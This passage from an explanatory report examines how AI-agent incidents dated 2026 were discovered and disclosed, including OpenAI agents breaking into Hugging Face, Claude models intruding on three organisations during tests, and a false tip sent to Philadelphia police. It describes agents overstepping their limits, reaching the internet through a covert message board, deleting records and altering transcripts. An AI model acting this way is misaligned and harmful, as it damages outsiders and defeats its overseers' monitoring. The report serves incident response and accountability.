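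The Post Office settled the case for about £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. By mid-2025, compensation had passed £1 billion.

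Under the EU's new presumptions, by contrast, a company that withholds its records risks a finding that its product was defective. But these presumptions apply to compensation claims, and would not protect someone whom a company accused of theft based on an agent's log. In January 2025 the British government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers in criminal cases. A court could instead require anyone relying on a log to show who could have altered it and to disclose its known faults.

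The subpostmasters noticed the false shortfalls long before any court did. Many rang the Post Office's helpline, and staff told them nobody else was having the problem.

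## Who noticed first in the incidents of 2026

The subpostmasters knew at once that something was wrong and which organisation to call. People affected by the agent incidents of 2026 knew less. Hugging Face detected an intruder but could not tell whose it was, and the Philadelphia police and at least two other organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The table compares three cases using the same set of dates, all in 2026.

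| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Claude in three security exercises | Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 11–13 July | From April | 18 July |
| The affected party noticed | By 16 July | Not before notice, at the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July | Not before notice |
| The developer discovered its agent's part | 20 July | 24 July | 28 September |
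| The developer told the affected party | 20 July | 27 July | 7 October |
| The public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | 9 October |
| Longest wait before discovery | 9 days | 3 to 4 months | 72 days |
| Wait between discovery and notice | Same day | 3 days | 9 days |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew what its agent had done. The police did not learn of the false tip for 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of them.

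### An intruder without a name

Agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and were active there until Monday. Hugging Face uses language models to sort the signals from its security monitoring, and this system connected several signals and flagged the break-in. On Thursday Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not know which model the agents ran on and had reported the attack to law enforcement, as it would with any unknown intruder.

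Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents over a log of the attacker's actions, with more than 17,000 events. In hours instead of days, they reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face does not explain where the log came from. One likely source is its own platform, because the attacker's agents passed commands and results through a dataset there, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

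The analysis nearly failed because Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, and the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A smaller victim might not have had such a model ready.

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's post. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. OpenAI discovered its involvement in the attack while investigating this activity, although the agents' actions inside its network had played no part in the attack.

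The investigation led to an account on another company's storage service, where the agents had kept files. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI wrote that the matching credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident, and that the other two matches strengthened the link. This caution was sensible, because many parties can use the same stolen credential, and the agents had used several that were openly available on the web. Hugging Face could not have identified OpenAI's agents from the credentials alone. OpenAI could have found the attack without help, because its agents' transcripts recorded it, but nobody had searched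 them for it.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package store. They had learned to leave each other messages in the store, and later to reach the internet through it.

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
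| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the network, and responders traced this to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the store crashed under the agents' traffic, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes it knew about |

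Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again.

In June and July the alerts worked, and people investigated them. But OpenAI reports that the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response. The June alert probably looked routine because a cybersecurity test is supposed to involve hacking.

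Stopping that one test in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were in later runs and used a different flaw. OpenAI would have had to suspend all such tests until it had confirmed that the agents were isolated. A better rule would be to pause all similar runs whenever an agent leaves its test area, and to resume them only when someone outside the testing team approves. False alarms would waste some computing time, but that is much less harmful than a break-in at another company.

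### What could have identified OpenAI sooner

The server name that Hugging Face found happened to work as an agent identifier. If Hugging Face had the name by 16 July, a public register linking server names to security contacts could have led it to OpenAI up to four days earlier. An identifier designed for the purpose might have worked less well. The agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended, so OpenAI's software would probably not have labelled their traffic. They also used other people's credentials, so an identifier tied to a credential would have identified the wrong person.

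Receipts would have gone to the wrong people too, but this could have been useful. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and checked that they worked. Under a system like Sello, those users would have received the receipts. Any of them who noticed an action they had not taken could have warned Hugging Face a day before the agents entered its production systems, although the receipts would not have named OpenAI.

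A witnessed log could have made the later investigation easier, though it would not have sped up the discovery. The agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their records. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its monitors use, but the METR and Redwood reviewers found small alterations in the transcripts they received. Outside checkpoints would have helped show whether a record had changed after it was logged.

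OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the July attack, so a duty to notify victims once a developer knows about them would have changed nothing. A duty that began when an agent went online without permission might have helped. On 26 May, other agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July attack. But if OpenAI had known about it and told Hugging Face in May, Hugging Face could have cancelled those credentials, and its security team would have had a contact at OpenAI during the larger attack in July.

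### Three break-ins found in old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April.

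On Monday it notified the organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the exercises. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected anything, and was still trying to contact the third. By September it had notified everyone affected.

In the most serious case, four runs got into one company's systems and a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic added in its September account that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If this company was one of the two that had noticed nothing, it missed the intrusion even though records had been deleted.

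One outsider did notice a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI had no obvious way to trace the package to Anthropic, because the model had registered its account with a free, disposable email address.

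If PyPI had issued a receipt for the upload, it would have gone to that address, the agent's own mailbox, rather than to the developer. A receipt can reach a developer only if the agent uses an account or token that the developer set up.

An identifier would have failed for a different reason. Anthropic and Irregular believed that the machines had no internet access, so they had no reason to label internet traffic. A company could route all traffic leaving its test networks through a gateway that labels it, even if it expects none. But an organisation that missed the intrusion would probably have missed the label too.

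Anthropic could have used a witnessed log to check its search, which missed a fourth incident, from January. If every test run had an entry in the log, an auditor could have compared the number of entries in the latest checkpoint with the total number of runs searched or deliberately excluded. If there were more entries than runs in that total, the auditor would have known in July that the search was incomplete. Anthropic did not need the log to detect tampering, because the original transcripts were available.

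A duty to notify victims within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about two days, but at least 85 days had already passed before discovery. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have exposed the problem sooner. Notifying victims also requires finding someone to contact, and the third organisation was hard to reach.

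### A false tip in the spam folder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty.

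The model had been doing an automated exercise in which it invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. Of the three cases, this one most resembles the case of the shop's agent and the glassmaker's contact form, because the agent used an ordinary website as any visitor could.

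Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and shut down the process that had sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October and met them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic says it shared the finding on 8 October, so it may be referring to the meeting. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, but when they looked, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

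The spam filter kept the false information from detectives, but it also made people less likely to notice that an AI agent was sending tips.

Anthropic disclosed the tip in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
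- getting around a token or a fee to reach data
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on the model's web access

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and wrote that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it makes the cases hard for outsiders to check. Police in Philadelphia gave their own account, which confirmed the main facts.

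The scan of 481 million transcripts that Anthropic published on 9 September had not revealed the tip, perhaps because a false tip is much less severe than the four break-ins. A search for the worst incidents will miss lesser ones that still matter to the people they affect.

### What would have helped the police

An agent identifier would have been more useful to the police than to Hugging Face, because the agent that sent the tip was not hiding. If its software had labelled the request, the website could have rejected the tip automatically or put it in a separate queue. A line in the message with a reference number and a contact address would have helped only if someone read the spam folder. But witnesses who send tips about murders may need to stay anonymous, and an identifier that leads back to the agent's user could expose someone who asked an agent to send a genuine tip.

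The website's record let the police confirm what had arrived and when, much as an unsigned receipt would. If the site had also sent Anthropic a signed receipt in July, the receipt might have gone unread, as the transcript did. A daily count of the forms that outside websites had accepted would have been more useful, because an employee can check one number much faster than thousands of transcripts.

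Nobody disputes what the agent wrote, so a witnessed log of its actions would have added little. A witnessed log of the investigation might have been more useful, because the police had no way to check Anthropic's stated discovery date of 28 September. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, which gives companies a reason to state a late date. If Anthropic had logged its monitors' warnings and its staff's decisions, with checkpoints held by a witness, an auditor could see whether anyone had flagged the tip earlier.

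A duty to tell the police within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward from 7 October to 1 October, cutting six of the 81 days.

### Three cases chosen by disclosure

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". A third does not change this. The cases come from two developers, and they are public because a developer or an affected organisation disclosed them. They exclude incidents that nobody noticed and those that a victim noticed but could never trace to an AI company. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

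The numbers are also too small to show how often victims notice. Even if half of all organisations detected such intrusions, there would be a one in four chance that both of the organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July would miss them.

Most of the incidents happened in tests, often with safeguards switched off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a reviewing model used in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies have an interest in saying so. Anthropic's October report also covers everyday work inside the company, including a researcher's statistics project in which Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

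The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the institute's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The case shows that an outside tester with its own records can publish an incident without waiting for the developer.

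In the three cases in the table, the developer also ran the agents and had kept the transcripts. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost its record of the false tip by 17 August, six weeks before Anthropic found its own record.

### A procedure for the next incident

The following procedure is for an organisation that suspects its agent has affected an outsider. The time limits are suggestions.

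1. **Preserve the evidence within an hour.** Pause the agent and any similar runs. Copy the transcripts, network logs and files the agent created to storage that agents cannot reach, stop automatic deletion, and send a checkpoint of the copy to an outside witness.
2. **Match records within a day.** List whatever the other side might also have: times, network addresses, server names, accounts and credentials. Search other runs for the same items, and compare the list with recent reports from outsiders.
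3. **Notify affected people within a day of a probable match.** Include bystanders as well as the organisation whose system the agent used.
4. **Publish an account within two weeks.** Correct it when new facts emerge.

Evidence may also be on other companies' systems. OpenAI removed the files in the outside storage account from public view but also preserved them, and credentials in them led to the match with Hugging Face. An investigator who deleted such files to protect the victim could destroy the best evidence of who the victim was.

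Companies may hesitate to exchange records while investigating a possible crime. They can compare hashes of credentials instead of the credentials themselves, if the credentials are too random to guess. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July. If they had compared hashes then, and OpenAI had already searched its agents' files, they might have found the match three days sooner. A victim that does not know whose agent it is dealing with could send its hashes to the security teams of the largest developers, though this would not help if the agent ran on an open-weight model.

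The first notice can be short. On 28 September Anthropic could have told the police the time and wording of the tip, asked them to disregard it and given them a number to call. It waited for a technical review instead, although the police did not need the review to find the message. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so they should state what is still uncertain. If nobody replies, the company can contact the organisation's web host or the national cybersecurity agency.

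A public account should give all five dates in the table at the start of this section and the date of the first internal warning. It should state how many runs the company searched and how it chose them. It should distinguish organisations that the agent affected from those that the company only informed. The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected by Claude's actions, but Anthropic had written only that it briefed the White House.

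Disclosing an incident can be useful even before anyone knows the cause. OpenAI already knew about the break-in when the credentials turned up because Hugging Face had posted about it. OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its own transcripts.

The operator of the shop's agent could post a notice on its complaints page and would hardly need a technical report. In the notice, the operator could explain that on Monday its agent gave a website a stranger's phone number, that it has asked the website to delete the number, and that anyone who gets unexpected calls about jars can quote the reference number given there.
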